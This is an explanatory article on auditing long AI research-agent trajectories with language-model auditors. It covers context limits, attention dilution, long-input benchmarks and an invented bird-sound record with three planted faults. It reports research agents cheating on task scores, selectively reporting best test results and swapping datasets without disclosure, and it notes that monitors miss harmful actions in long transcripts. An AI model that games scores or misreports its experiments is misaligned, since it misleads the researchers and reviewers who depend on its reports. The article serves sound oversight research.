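# Auditing long AI agent trajectories and experiment logs with language models

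## What a research run leaves behind and what an auditor must find in it

In an automated research system, a language model does the work of an experimental scientist. It proposes an idea, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the results to decide what to try next. This can go on for days, and at the end the model writes a report. Many of these systems work on machine learning, where the experiments are themselves software. Anyone who wants to rely on the report has to check it, but few people have time to read everything the system did. So a second language model, the auditor, reads the record of the run and looks for faults. The auditor may work alone or inside a larger program.

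Some records are too long for the auditor to load, and a model makes uneven use of those it can load.

### Tokens, windows and trajectories

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Ordinary English averages about four characters per token. The model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, everything in a request counts toward that limit, including the standing instructions, every earlier message, every tool result, and the answer the model is writing. Several of Anthropic's models have a window of 1 million tokens, while others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, have 200,000. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. If the input alone exceeds the window,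 Anthropic's servers reject the request with an error rather than having the model read only part of it, so whoever runs the audit has to decide what to leave out.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and the ordered steps of one agent run make up its trajectory. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, write a trajectory as

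τ = (s₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)

where s₀ is the task and the starting files, each r is a stretch of the agent's private reasoning, each a is a command that the agent types, and each o is whatever the terminal prints back. If every entry after s₀ counts as one step, a run of 300 commands has 900 steps.

Besides the trajectory, the full record of a research run holds the code with all its edits, the configuration files that set each experiment's options, the logs that training scripts print (error rates, timings, warnings), the result files and the final report. These parts overlap. A script appears in the trajectory when the agent writes it and again on disk, but the copy on disk is the last version, and earlier ones may survive only in the trajectory. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) sets out a standard under which an independent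 auditor could recover, for each claim in the report, the evidence behind it, the operation that introduced it and the evaluation used to accept or reject it. Real records can be much less organized. One discussed below was a single working directory in which chat logs, scripts, data and figures had piled up in the order the agent made them.

### How a record grows

Most of a trajectory is text that the agent did not write. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs of web-searching agents to test a method of auditing them. The average trajectory held 65,100 tokens, of which 49,100 (about three quarters) were search results and web pages returned by tools, and 15,300 were the agent's own reasoning. The average length of a failed run ranged from 24,000 to 118,300 tokens, depending on the model.

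Repetition makes the logs longer still. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the program around it usually resends the whole history each time. If each iteration adds c tokens, the nth call carries about cn tokens and the n calls together carry about cn²/2. Jabbarvaziri (2026), in *Remember, Don't Re-read*, measured this on a small task, speeding up a 100-line Python function over 40 iterations, with every earlier version of the code and its timings in each prompt. The last call exceeded 80,000 tokens, and the whole run used about 1.28 million. An auditor who receives every call in full, rather than the history once, would therefore have about sixteen times as much text to read, nearly all of it duplicate.

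A research run can also contain many experiments. Jabbarvaziri cites a demonstration by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent ran about 700 experiments in two days. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on estimating the distances of galaxies in which the system, steered by an astronomer, trained 190 model configurations over 16 rounds. Each training run prints its own log, and the logs look much alike. File edits pile up too, particularly when the agent reprints a whole file to change two lines.

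The storage format also affects how many tokens a trajectory takes up. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of 1,170 trajectories in which agents develop scientific ideas, contains 92.19 million tokens as message text and 135.98 million in the JSON it is stored in. About 30% of the trajectories fit within 64,000 tokens as message text, but only 1.5% do as JSON.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded successful runs on software repairs, web research and office work. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gathered twelve real agent sessions, 112 megabytes in all, to test a parser for agent logs.

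| Kind of record | Typical size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs, 96 successful runs | 8,800 tokens (average) | Chen and colleagues |
| Web research, 79 successful runs | 35,300 tokens (average) | Chen and colleagues |
| Web search, 1,243 failed runs | 65,100 tokens (average), 49,100 of them tool returns | Liang and colleagues |
| Office tasks, 25 successful runs | 122,800 tokens (average) | Chen and colleagues |
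| Machine-learning research, 169 runs | 1.06 million characters (median) | Li and colleagues |
| Long agent sessions, 12 | 11 megabytes, about 6 million tokens (median) | Pakhomov and Nijkamp |

These rows are not fully comparable. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that their agent solved in all three attempts, which probably favours short runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose their sessions partly for size, and their files contain so many formatting marks that a token covers only 1.73 characters. Their median session is several times longer than any context window mentioned above.

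The 169 runs that Li and colleagues assembled come closest to the subject here, since all are attempts at machine-learning research. Their lengths are reported in characters, so the median run would be about 270,000 tokens at four characters per token or about 615,000 at 1.73, and the true figure presumably lies between. The longest run had 3.8 million characters and 1,901 commands. Every run contains some form of cheating on the task's score, which arose naturally in 41 runs and was planted in 128. The median run has 264 commands, exactly one of which is part of the cheat, though a few runs have many more, up to 383.

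### Is the record worth reading?

Reading only the report is less work for a reviewer, but whether it is enough depends on what the record adds. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*.

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the training data, then use the validation data to compare versions and make choices. They keep the test data aside for one final measurement, because a score on data that has influenced the model, or the choice of model, comes out too high.

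Luo and colleagues studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can turn a task description into a finished paper without human help. They looked for four faults: picking easy datasets that flatter the method (inappropriate benchmark selection), letting test data into training (data leakage), reporting whichever measure looks best (metric misuse), and running many experiments but reporting only those with the best test scores (post-hoc selection bias). They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could recognise the data from its training.

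Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data. Both sometimes swapped in a smaller or home-made dataset, and they did not always disclose this in the finished papers. Selective reporting was the clearest problem. Each system has a scoring component that selects which experiment to carry forward. The researchers gave that component five candidates ranked from best to worst, then reversed the test scores but left the training and validation scores unchanged. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom-ranked candidate before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

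Because a reader of the paper sees only the winning experiment, the second half of the study examined auditing. For each fault, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Where the two systems had not produced enough examples, as with leakage and metric misuse, the researchers planted the fault by hand and altered the logs to match. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-preview then answered yes or no on whether each project had the fault, given either the task description and paper alone or those plus the logs and code. In the table, recall is the share of faulty projects that the model flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound projects that it flagged.

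| Fault | Recall, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Overall accuracy was 51.4% from the paper alone, which is close to chance on a balanced set, and 74.0% with logs and code. Adding the logs and code helped most with leakage, where the evidence is in the code.

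With a false alarm rate of 30%, a larger share of flags will be wrong when faults are rare than on a balanced set. If one project in ten has a given fault, then among 100 projects the auditor would catch about 8 of the 10 faulty ones and also flag 27 of the 90 sound ones, so roughly three flags in four would be wrong.

Selective reporting had the lowest recall, 67%, even though the auditor's prompt included every attempted configuration with its log. This may be because detecting this fault, unlike the others, requires comparing all the runs, but the study does not establish that. Two of the four rules in the prompt concern a gap between the reported test score and the training and validation scores, which a reader can check one run at a time. The prompt template in the appendix also ends by asking whether the paper involves *data leakage*. This is most likely a copying error, but if the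 working prompt had the same wording, the 67% is hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues give no log lengths, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the auditor missed more in longer records.

Their auditor was also a 2025 model, and a fairly light one. Queen and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger auditors and a different kind of fault. They took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research systems working on the same star-classification data, falsified 25 of each 50 to inflate the results, and asked an auditor to find the false ones. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol reached an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the record from their own system. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct.) The score fell to 0.268 when the auditor had only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would score 0.67, and a score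 of 0.268 means that the auditor missed at least about two thirds of the false claims.

The newer evidence supports the same conclusion more strongly, but it covers an easier case. Queen and colleagues changed only the report, so the record always held a true value that contradicted the false one. When the experiment itself is faulty, the report and the record can agree. Queen and colleagues note a related limitation: their scores measure how well an auditor detects errors in a record, not whether the science is right. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* also points out that a trace can be a faithful record of a biased benchmark.

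Human reviewers also benefit from the record, at least when a model reads it with them. Queen and colleagues ran a small trial with four participants in each group, and each participant had an hour. Reviewers who had the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors, while those who also had the full record and a model auditor they could question found an average of 3.5.

### Finding, linking and accounting

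The auditors in that study missed things even though the evidence was in the record every time. Their misses suggest dividing an auditor's work into three tasks that go wrong for different reasons.

The simplest task is finding one detail. One falsified report gave the rate at which a classifier confused two rare kinds of star as 34% instead of the true 43%. The true figure appeared in the output of a notebook (a file that mixes code with its results) but not in the main results table. Five of nine auditors caught the change. A single passage is enough to answer a question like this, so an auditor can stop once it has found and understood that passage.

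Linking several details is harder because no single passage is wrong by itself. In another case, the report no longer included a warning that the agent had used the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was spread across separate experiments, and all three auditors missed it. Three of six auditors missed an inflated coverage figure when the obvious summary only referred to a second file that held the true value. Queen and colleagues also describe a success, in which an auditor noticed that a model was relying on stored predictions, traced them to a download of test data that the agent had been told to avoid, and identified the round in which it happened. The number of possible links grows much faster than the length of the record. Going from 40 files to 80 raises the number of pairs from 780 to 3,160.

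Accounting for everything means establishing a total, or establishing that nothing is missing. An auditor may need to find out how many models the agent trained, whether it reported all of them, and if not, how it chose which to report. The published account of the galaxy project gives the number of configurations as 190 and presents two of the best. To confirm that number, an auditor would have to avoid counting a restarted run twice and find every configuration, since even a careful reading of nine tenths of the record would give a wrong total.

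The tasks differ most clearly when the record contains a fault. To confirm that a record is sound, an auditor has to read all of it whichever task it is doing, because the only fault could be in a part it skipped.

### An invented record with three faults

The following record is invented so that different auditing methods can be applied to the same case. Its size is realistic, toward the upper end of the estimate for Li and colleagues' median run.

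An agent must train a model to recognise bird species from 20,000 short sound recordings. The record of its work is 600,000 tokens long. The trajectory has 900 steps, or about 300 commands with the reasoning before each and the output after it. The agent carries out 48 training runs, and their logs, at around 6,000 tokens each, take up nearly half of the record. The full record fits in a window of 1 million tokens. To use a model with a 200,000-token window, an auditor would have to cut the record into at least four pieces, since the instructions and the answer need room as well.

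Fault A appears in a single log line near token 310,000. At the start of training run 22, the script fails to find the validation file, prints a warning and loads the test file instead. It then uses test scores to decide when to stop training. The warning is about 25 tokens long, or roughly 0.004% of the record. Nothing after it looks odd, because the script still labels its scores "validation accuracy", so an auditor has to find that one line to catch the fault.

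Fault B is a data leak that an auditor can find only by reading two scripts and an edit to one of them. At step 40 the agent writes a split script, which shuffles the recordings and saves 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The shuffle depends on a starting number, the seed, which is set to 7. At step 210, before any training, the agent changes the seed to 19 because one species had far too few recordings in the validation data, and runs the script again. All 48 training runs use the new files. At step 610 the agent writes an evaluation script that, instead of loading the saved test file, repeats the shuffle with seed 7 and takes the last tenth. The two shuffles are unrelated, so the models trained on about 80% of the 2,000 recordings in this "test" set, or about 1,600.

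Each script is sensible when read alone. The leak is visible only when an auditor compares the evaluation script with the version of the split script from step 210. An auditor who uses the agent's original version from step 40 will find that the seeds match, and may well conclude that nothing is wrong.

Fault C is in the final report, which presents 5 training runs as all that the agent made, when it made 48. Every log is accurate, and no line of the record states the fault. In one sense C is the easiest of the three to catch, because an auditor needs to find only a sixth run to prove the claim false. But what happened to the other 43 runs matters more to a reader of the report. The omission is careless if they were crashes and false starts, but if they finished with worse scores, the 5 reported runs are a selection and the headline result is too good. To tell which, the auditor needs a complete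 list of runs, with a score or a reason for stopping beside each one.

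## Why details are missed in a long input that fits the window

An auditor with a window of 1 million tokens can load the whole bird-sound record and still miss the warning that reveals fault A. Models often do worse on a long text than on a short one containing the same facts, even when the long text fills only part of the window. A model's effective context length for a task is the longest input on which it still does the task about as well as on short input. This length is much shorter for some tasks than for others.

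### How a model draws on distant text

Inside a language model, each token is a list of numbers, or vector, and the model passes all the vectors through dozens of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it, through an operation called attention. The layer first computes three new vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of each available token, entry by entry, and sums the results, which gives every available token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Finally, the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. In symbols, the weight on token j is

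wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

where q is the query, kⱼ is the key of token j, d is the number of entries in each of these vectors, and the sum runs over every token the model can draw on.

Since the weights add up to 1, each extra token, even an irrelevant one, takes a little weight from the rest. Suppose one token carries the fact the model needs, and its score (the quantity inside "exp") is 10 higher than that of each of n irrelevant tokens. Its weight is then e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n), or about 22,026/(22,026 + n).

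| Irrelevant tokens | Weight on the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 68.8% |
| 100,000 | 18.1% |
| 600,000 | 3.5% |

Attention dilution is the drop in a relevant token's attention weight as irrelevant tokens are added. A model can offset it by giving the relevant token a higher score, and the increase doesn't need to be large because attention weights depend exponentially on scores. If the number of irrelevant tokens rises from 10,000 to 600,000, the relevant token's score lead over them has to grow only from 10 to 14.1 to keep its weight at 68.8%.

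Near matches reduce the relevant token's attention weight far more per token than unrelated text does. If 47 other tokens each score 1 below the relevant one, its weight falls to 5.5%, even with no other text in the input. An auditor looking for one odd line among 48 training logs with the same layout may face this problem.

The example is much simpler than a real model, in which each layer runs many attention calculations side by side. These use different queries and keys, so one may pick out a fact that the others miss. A weight of 3.5% may also be enough for the model to use the fact if the irrelevant values mostly cancel out. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to expect lower accuracy on long inputs, but it doesn't show how much lower.

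### Distance and training

Reordering the earlier tokens would not change the weight the formula gives each one, so designers have to add information about position. GPT-2 and OPT, two older model families, learn a vector for each position and combine it with the token's own vector. Meta's Llama models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the score for two tokens reflects how far apart they are.

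With either method, the model has to learn from its training texts how to handle distant positions, and it gets few examples. A text of 100,000 tokens has 99,999 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair 99,999 tokens apart, and few texts are that long. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the trouble with long inputs to a bias of this kind that models learn in training.

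If they are right, more training on long texts should help, and in at least one case it did. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through extra training on long inputs. At first the model was worst at predicting an answer when the relevant sentence lay between 30% and 80% of the way through the text. This weakness shrank substantially as training went on, so it is not a fixed consequence of the attention formula.

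### Does more attention mean better recall?

The simplest version of this account is that a model recalls a fact poorly because it gives the fact too little attention. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this on small models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They first measured how attention falls with distance. The average attention weight at a distance of 80 tokens was lower than at 5 tokens by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and 82% in an OPT model of similar size.

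They then shifted attention directly by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they thought might relay information along a sentence. This raised the weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model. In OPT, gains at short distances offset losses at longer ones. Predictions got worse in a larger Llama model, although that result rests on only two repetitions.

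This is good evidence that extra attention does not help in itself. It is weaker evidence about dilution, because the extra weight went to function words and not to the fact the model needed. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the shift only at a distance of 5 tokens.

In a separate test of recall, Dangal and Shakya planted four sentences with invented names and checked whether a model ranked the right name above the other three. Llama and OPT both scored about 36% at a distance of 10 tokens. At 80 tokens OPT reached 84.0% and Llama 58.5%, while GPT-2 stayed below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the rate at which attention decays does not predict recall. Their figures don't show this very clearly, since OPT had the slowest decay of the three and the best recall, and GPT-2 had the fastest decay and the worst recall. Better evidence for their conclusion is that recall in Llama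 and OPT rose with distance while attention fell. But the four facts were also further apart at the longer distances, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

These measurements cover at most 100 tokens and models of at most 3.2 billion parameters. They give reason not to treat attention weights as a measure of what a model uses, but they don't show how much dilution matters across 300,000 tokens. A better test is to remove the competing tokens, as Du and colleagues did in an experiment described below.

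### Is the middle still the weak spot?

The best-known finding about long inputs comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that a passage that is hard to use may still contain the answer, so the finding doesn't mean that the middle of an input can safely be cut, although some readers took it that way.

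Only some newer models still have the U-shaped curve. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 extracted literally stated facts almost perfectly at every position. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to about 80% exactly halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest U, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference dropped to nearly 50% in the middle.

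The surrounding text also affects whether a model misses a detail. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either at the end of an input or in the middle, and filled the rest with solved maths problems, unsolved ones, or unrelated prose. They tested nine models with 50 problems per condition. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% at the end and 68% in the middle. Three other new models (GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) had middle scores within 6 percentage points of their end scores.

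When the filler was unsolved problems, all four new models lost between 16 and 56 points if the problem they had to solve was in the middle. Unrelated prose did little harm to three of the five older models at any length. Among the older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Adding a copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their end-position score.

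So the models could solve the intended problem but often worked on the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be confusion between similar questions more than position. Either would concern an auditor, since research logs contain many similar passages.

The effect of position varies with the task. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tested questions about long programs and found that most models favoured information near the end, particularly in COBOL, an old business programming language. *MGAL* (2026) found that models did worse in the middle of the input on questions about words and paragraphs, but most did best there when choosing a missing sentence, apparently by relying on shallow cues such as repeated words. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed a rule at five different points in a coding agent's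 instruction file and detected no U-shaped effect, although its statistical tests could have missed a small one.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) repeated the 2023 test on a small scale, with 40 questions and one model, and again found that position mattered. When the right document came first, going from 10 documents to 30 made almost no difference.

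Someone planning an audit can therefore reasonably suspect that a model will miss details in the middle of the input, but can't rely on the weak spot being there. A team that depends on one model would have to plant test faults at several depths in its own records to learn where that model misses them.

### Length alone

In all of these tests, a model could fail because it did not find the relevant passage. Du and colleagues tested how models perform when they can find it. They used short questions on maths, general knowledge and programming, and a simple task of adding up variables. They put the necessary information at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. To check retrieval, they separately asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word.

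At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could do this exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They then masked the filler so that the attention calculation skipped it. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on adding up variables fell from 97% to 47%, and its score on general knowledge fell from 62.8% to 41.7%. A second model, Mistral-7B, lost 7.9 to 34 points, depending on the task.

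The masked tokens had no attention weight, so these losses can't come from dilution, but they can come from unfamiliar distances between tokens. This supports the view that training is a large part of the problem. The effect may be much smaller in better models. Du and colleagues also gave blank filler to three commercial models of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 kept a perfect score on adding up variables, and Gemini improved on the maths problems. They could not run the masking test on those models, and nobody appears to have repeated it on a 2026 model.

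They also tried having the model copy out the relevant information first, then answer from a new prompt containing only that copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. An auditor could similarly quote the suspicious passages first and then judge them in a new prompt, but this wouldn't help with any passage it failed to quote.

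### When the wording does not match

A model finds a passage more easily when the question uses the same words. The benchmark NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", uses questions that don't share words with the relevant passage. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with the city. The sentence about Yuki may get an attention score hardly higher than those of many other sentences about people and places, so its margin is much smaller and easier to lose than if it shared words with the question.

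An auditor often has to find details that share no wording with the instruction. The instruction may be to look for data leakage, while the log mentions only a missing file and the path of a replacement. An instruction to report anything wrong doesn't describe any particular line. Scores on tests that quote or describe their target are therefore likely to overestimate how well a model will do at open-ended auditing.

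### When the answer needs many facts

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) compared questions about one document with questions that combine several, using 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models. A program generated the documents from a database, so every question had a known answer and scoring needed no human or model judge.

Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 did worse on the longer input. The median loss in overall accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, with losses ranging from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, which rose from 24.8% to 28.6%. It got most questions wrong at both lengths, so the gain is probably noise.

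Some of the questions were about things that did not appear in the documents, and the correct response was to say so. Models generally invented answers to a larger share of these questions as the input got longer. For Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, the most resilient model, the share rose from 7.0% at 32,000 tokens to 8.0% at 128,000 and 10.3% at 200,000. For GLM 4.6, it rose from 7.0% to 13.8% and then to about 70%. That model's overall accuracy fell from 93.3% at the shortest length to 37.7% at the longest, although its window officially covers all three. An auditor with this failing would miss faults and might also describe a training run that never took place.

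Scores fell most on questions that combined several documents. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about one document, and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that required counting, adding or comparing across documents. Part of the extra loss may come from the test design, since the longer inputs contained more documents. Roig also notes that these questions mix failures to find information with failures to calculate, and keeping a running total is itself hard for a model.

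The more facts an answer depends on, the more likely the model is to miss at least one. If it recalls each of k facts with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of recalling all of them is pᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows.

| Chance of recalling each fact | All of 3 facts | All of 10 facts | All of 48 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 59.9% | 8.5% |
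| 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 61.7% |
| 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.8% |

Fault B in the bird-sound record depends on about three facts, while a complete account of fault C needs the outcomes of all 48 training runs. An auditor with a 95% chance of recalling each outcome would recall 45.6 on average, but would recall all 48 less than one time in ten. A list of 45 or 46 runs looks complete to anyone who doesn't already know there should be 48.

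The assumption of independence is doubtful because the logs share a format, so an auditor that misreads one is likely to misread others. If misses cluster in this way, a complete list is more likely. With 99% recall per run, the chance of a complete list could be anywhere from 52%, if the auditor never misses two runs in the same list, to 99%, if it always recalls either all the runs or none.

### What current models score

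Roig's study covers only open-weight models and stops at 200,000 tokens, a third of the length of the bird-sound record. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, including commercial ones, at eight lengths that double from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Their 6,438 test items fall into three groups. Foundational tasks, which need only the text itself, are retrieving a passage, aggregating scattered items and reasoning over a network of links. Application tasks include answering questions, understanding code and remembering a long conversation. "Holistic" tasks are realistic problems at their original lengths.

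For each task in the first two groups, Huang and colleagues plot the score at every length, join the points with straight lines, and average the line's height over two ranges, up to 128,000 tokens and up to 1 million. The stretch from 512,000 to 1 million tokens accounts for about half of the longer average. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three groups' average scores, so it drops sharply if any one of them is low.

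| Model | Overall, to 128K | Overall, to 1M | Foundational, to 128K | Foundational, to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 86.4 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 |

On average, the 26 models lost 24.3% of their overall score when the range extended to 1 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, at 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 lost the most, at 60.5%. The overall score somewhat understates the effect of length because its holistic part is the same in both columns.

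For some models, the loss is partly due to window size. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives the window of GPT-5.2 as 256,000 tokens, so at the two longest input lengths the model never received most of the text. Its drop from 88.0 to 58.7 therefore can't be read as a failure to use what it had loaded.

Scores generally fell most on retrieval and question answering, and fell little on code understanding in most models. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 85.0 to 49.7 on retrieval but still scored 98.3 on learning to label new items from a long list of examples. A model's good score on one long-input task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

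### Have newer models solved the problem?

Newer models have quickly improved on the scores reported in *ATLAS* for one of its retrieval tests. In this test, the model is given a long conversation in which a user makes the same request eight times and gets eight different responses, and it must reproduce a particular one. The scores below come from CodingFleet, a website that compares models, and from the programmer Simon Willison, who reported OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

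| Model | Eight-request test near 1 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Willison suggests that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting weaknesses of long inputs, and that seems right for this kind of task. Judging by the attention arithmetic, the test should be hard, because the eight responses answer the same request and the model has to tell near matches apart across a very long text. However, Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor.

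Following a chain of links is further from being solved. The GraphWalks benchmark fills the input with a list of one-way links between points. In the easier version, the model must name every point that links directly to a given point. In the harder version, it starts from one point and follows the links outwards for a set number of steps. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's technical report, gives scores out of 100 for Claude Mythos 5, which according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page has the same capabilities as the more widely available Fable 5. At 1 million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the easier version and 79.4 on the harder one. At 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 on the harder version.

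The input is 1 million tokens long in both versions, so the 18-point gap comes from the task. Each step in the harder version depends on the one before, so one missed link can make every later step wrong. Newer models are improving on this version too, as Claude Opus 4.8 had scored only 68.1 on it at that length.

The claim that long inputs are no longer a problem is thus well supported when the request identifies a passage and that passage alone is enough to answer it. The claim is less well supported when the answer depends on many passages, and these scores barely measure how well an auditor performs when it doesn't know what it is looking for. Models that screen coding agents' transcripts for harmful actions also miss more of those actions when the transcripts are very long.

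### The warning at token 310,000

Detecting Fault A takes only one fact, the warning, but other conditions can make that warning easier to miss. It appears about 52% of the way through the record, where some models are weakest. It is among 48 logs with the same layout, and if the other runs print harmless warnings, there will be many similar lines. It also reports a missing file, which an auditor looking for "data leakage" or "errors in the method" has to recognise as relevant.

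The auditor's instructions can change this last condition. If they include a question about which file each training run loaded for validation, and whether any run loaded a different one, the question shares words with the warning and the task becomes much more like the eight-request test. A model as good as GPT-6 Astra would then probably find the line. But such questions cover only the faults that their writer anticipated.

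After finding the warning, the auditor still has to work out what it means for the later scores in run 22. If the model reasons less well over a long input, it may quote the warning correctly but dismiss it as a harmless fallback. Copying the warning, the stopping rule and a few of the later scores into a new prompt of perhaps 1,000 tokens would remove that difficulty and take very little extra compute.

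## How links between files, versions and log entries are lost

An auditor can catch fault A by finding one line. Fault B, the data leak, arises only from the combination of two scripts and an edit, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens apart.

### Links an auditor has to rebuild

The easiest link to follow is between a function and the code that calls it. A training script may call a function defined in another file, and an auditor needs both files to know what the script does. In the bird-sound record, the code that loads the test file when the validation file is missing could be in a helper file, and the training script alone would then look harmless. But the function's name appears in both files, so an auditor can find the second file by searching for the name.

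A saved configuration file may not show which settings a run used. A run takes its settings from the file, command-line options (which usually override the file), and default values in the code. An agent that makes 48 training runs may also edit the same configuration file before each one, so the copy left on disk describes only the last run.

An auditor also has to match each run with its log and each log with the numbers in the report. A restarted run may add to its old log or overwrite it. A reported accuracy of 91.3% may appear in the log as 0.9127, or it may be an average of three runs that appears in no log at all. A program can do part of this tracing.

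The hardest link to recover is between a version of a file and the moment the agent ran it, because it usually isn't recorded. When the agent types a command such as "python split.py", the computer runs whatever that file contains at the time.

### Which version ran?

To know what a file contained at step 610, an auditor has to start from a complete earlier copy and apply every later edit in order. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, write this rule as

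sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, eₜ)

where s₀ is the complete copy, eₜ is the t-th successful edit, sₜ is the file after that edit, and U is the operation of applying it. In the bird-sound record, the split script appears in full at step 40. The edit at step 210 may contain only the old line with seed 7 and the new line with seed 19, so the complete script with seed 19 may never appear in the trajectory.

Trajectories can contain outdated copies of files, because each time an agent opens a file, its contents are added to the trajectory and stay the same even if the file later changes. Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *CORVUS* that 834 of 3,207 file reads (26%) by Claude Sonnet 4 were of files it had already read. Agents sometimes work from an old copy and try to replace text that is no longer in the file. The failed edit alerts the agent to the problem, but an auditor who relies on the same old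 copy gets no error message.

Zheng and colleagues gave the agent only the current version of each relevant file before every step, which cut the average input by 9% to 50%. This could make auditing harder, because the trajectory then holds only a note that the agent opened the file, and the auditor has no earlier copies to check its reconstruction against.

The reconstruction is needed because the files on disk at the end of a run may differ from the versions that the agent ran. Fault B can be found without it, since the split script on disk still has seed 19. But if the agent had set the seed back to 7 at step 700 without running the script again, both scripts on disk would use seed 7, although every model had trained on the split from seed 19. Comparing the final scripts would then suggest that the evaluation was sound.

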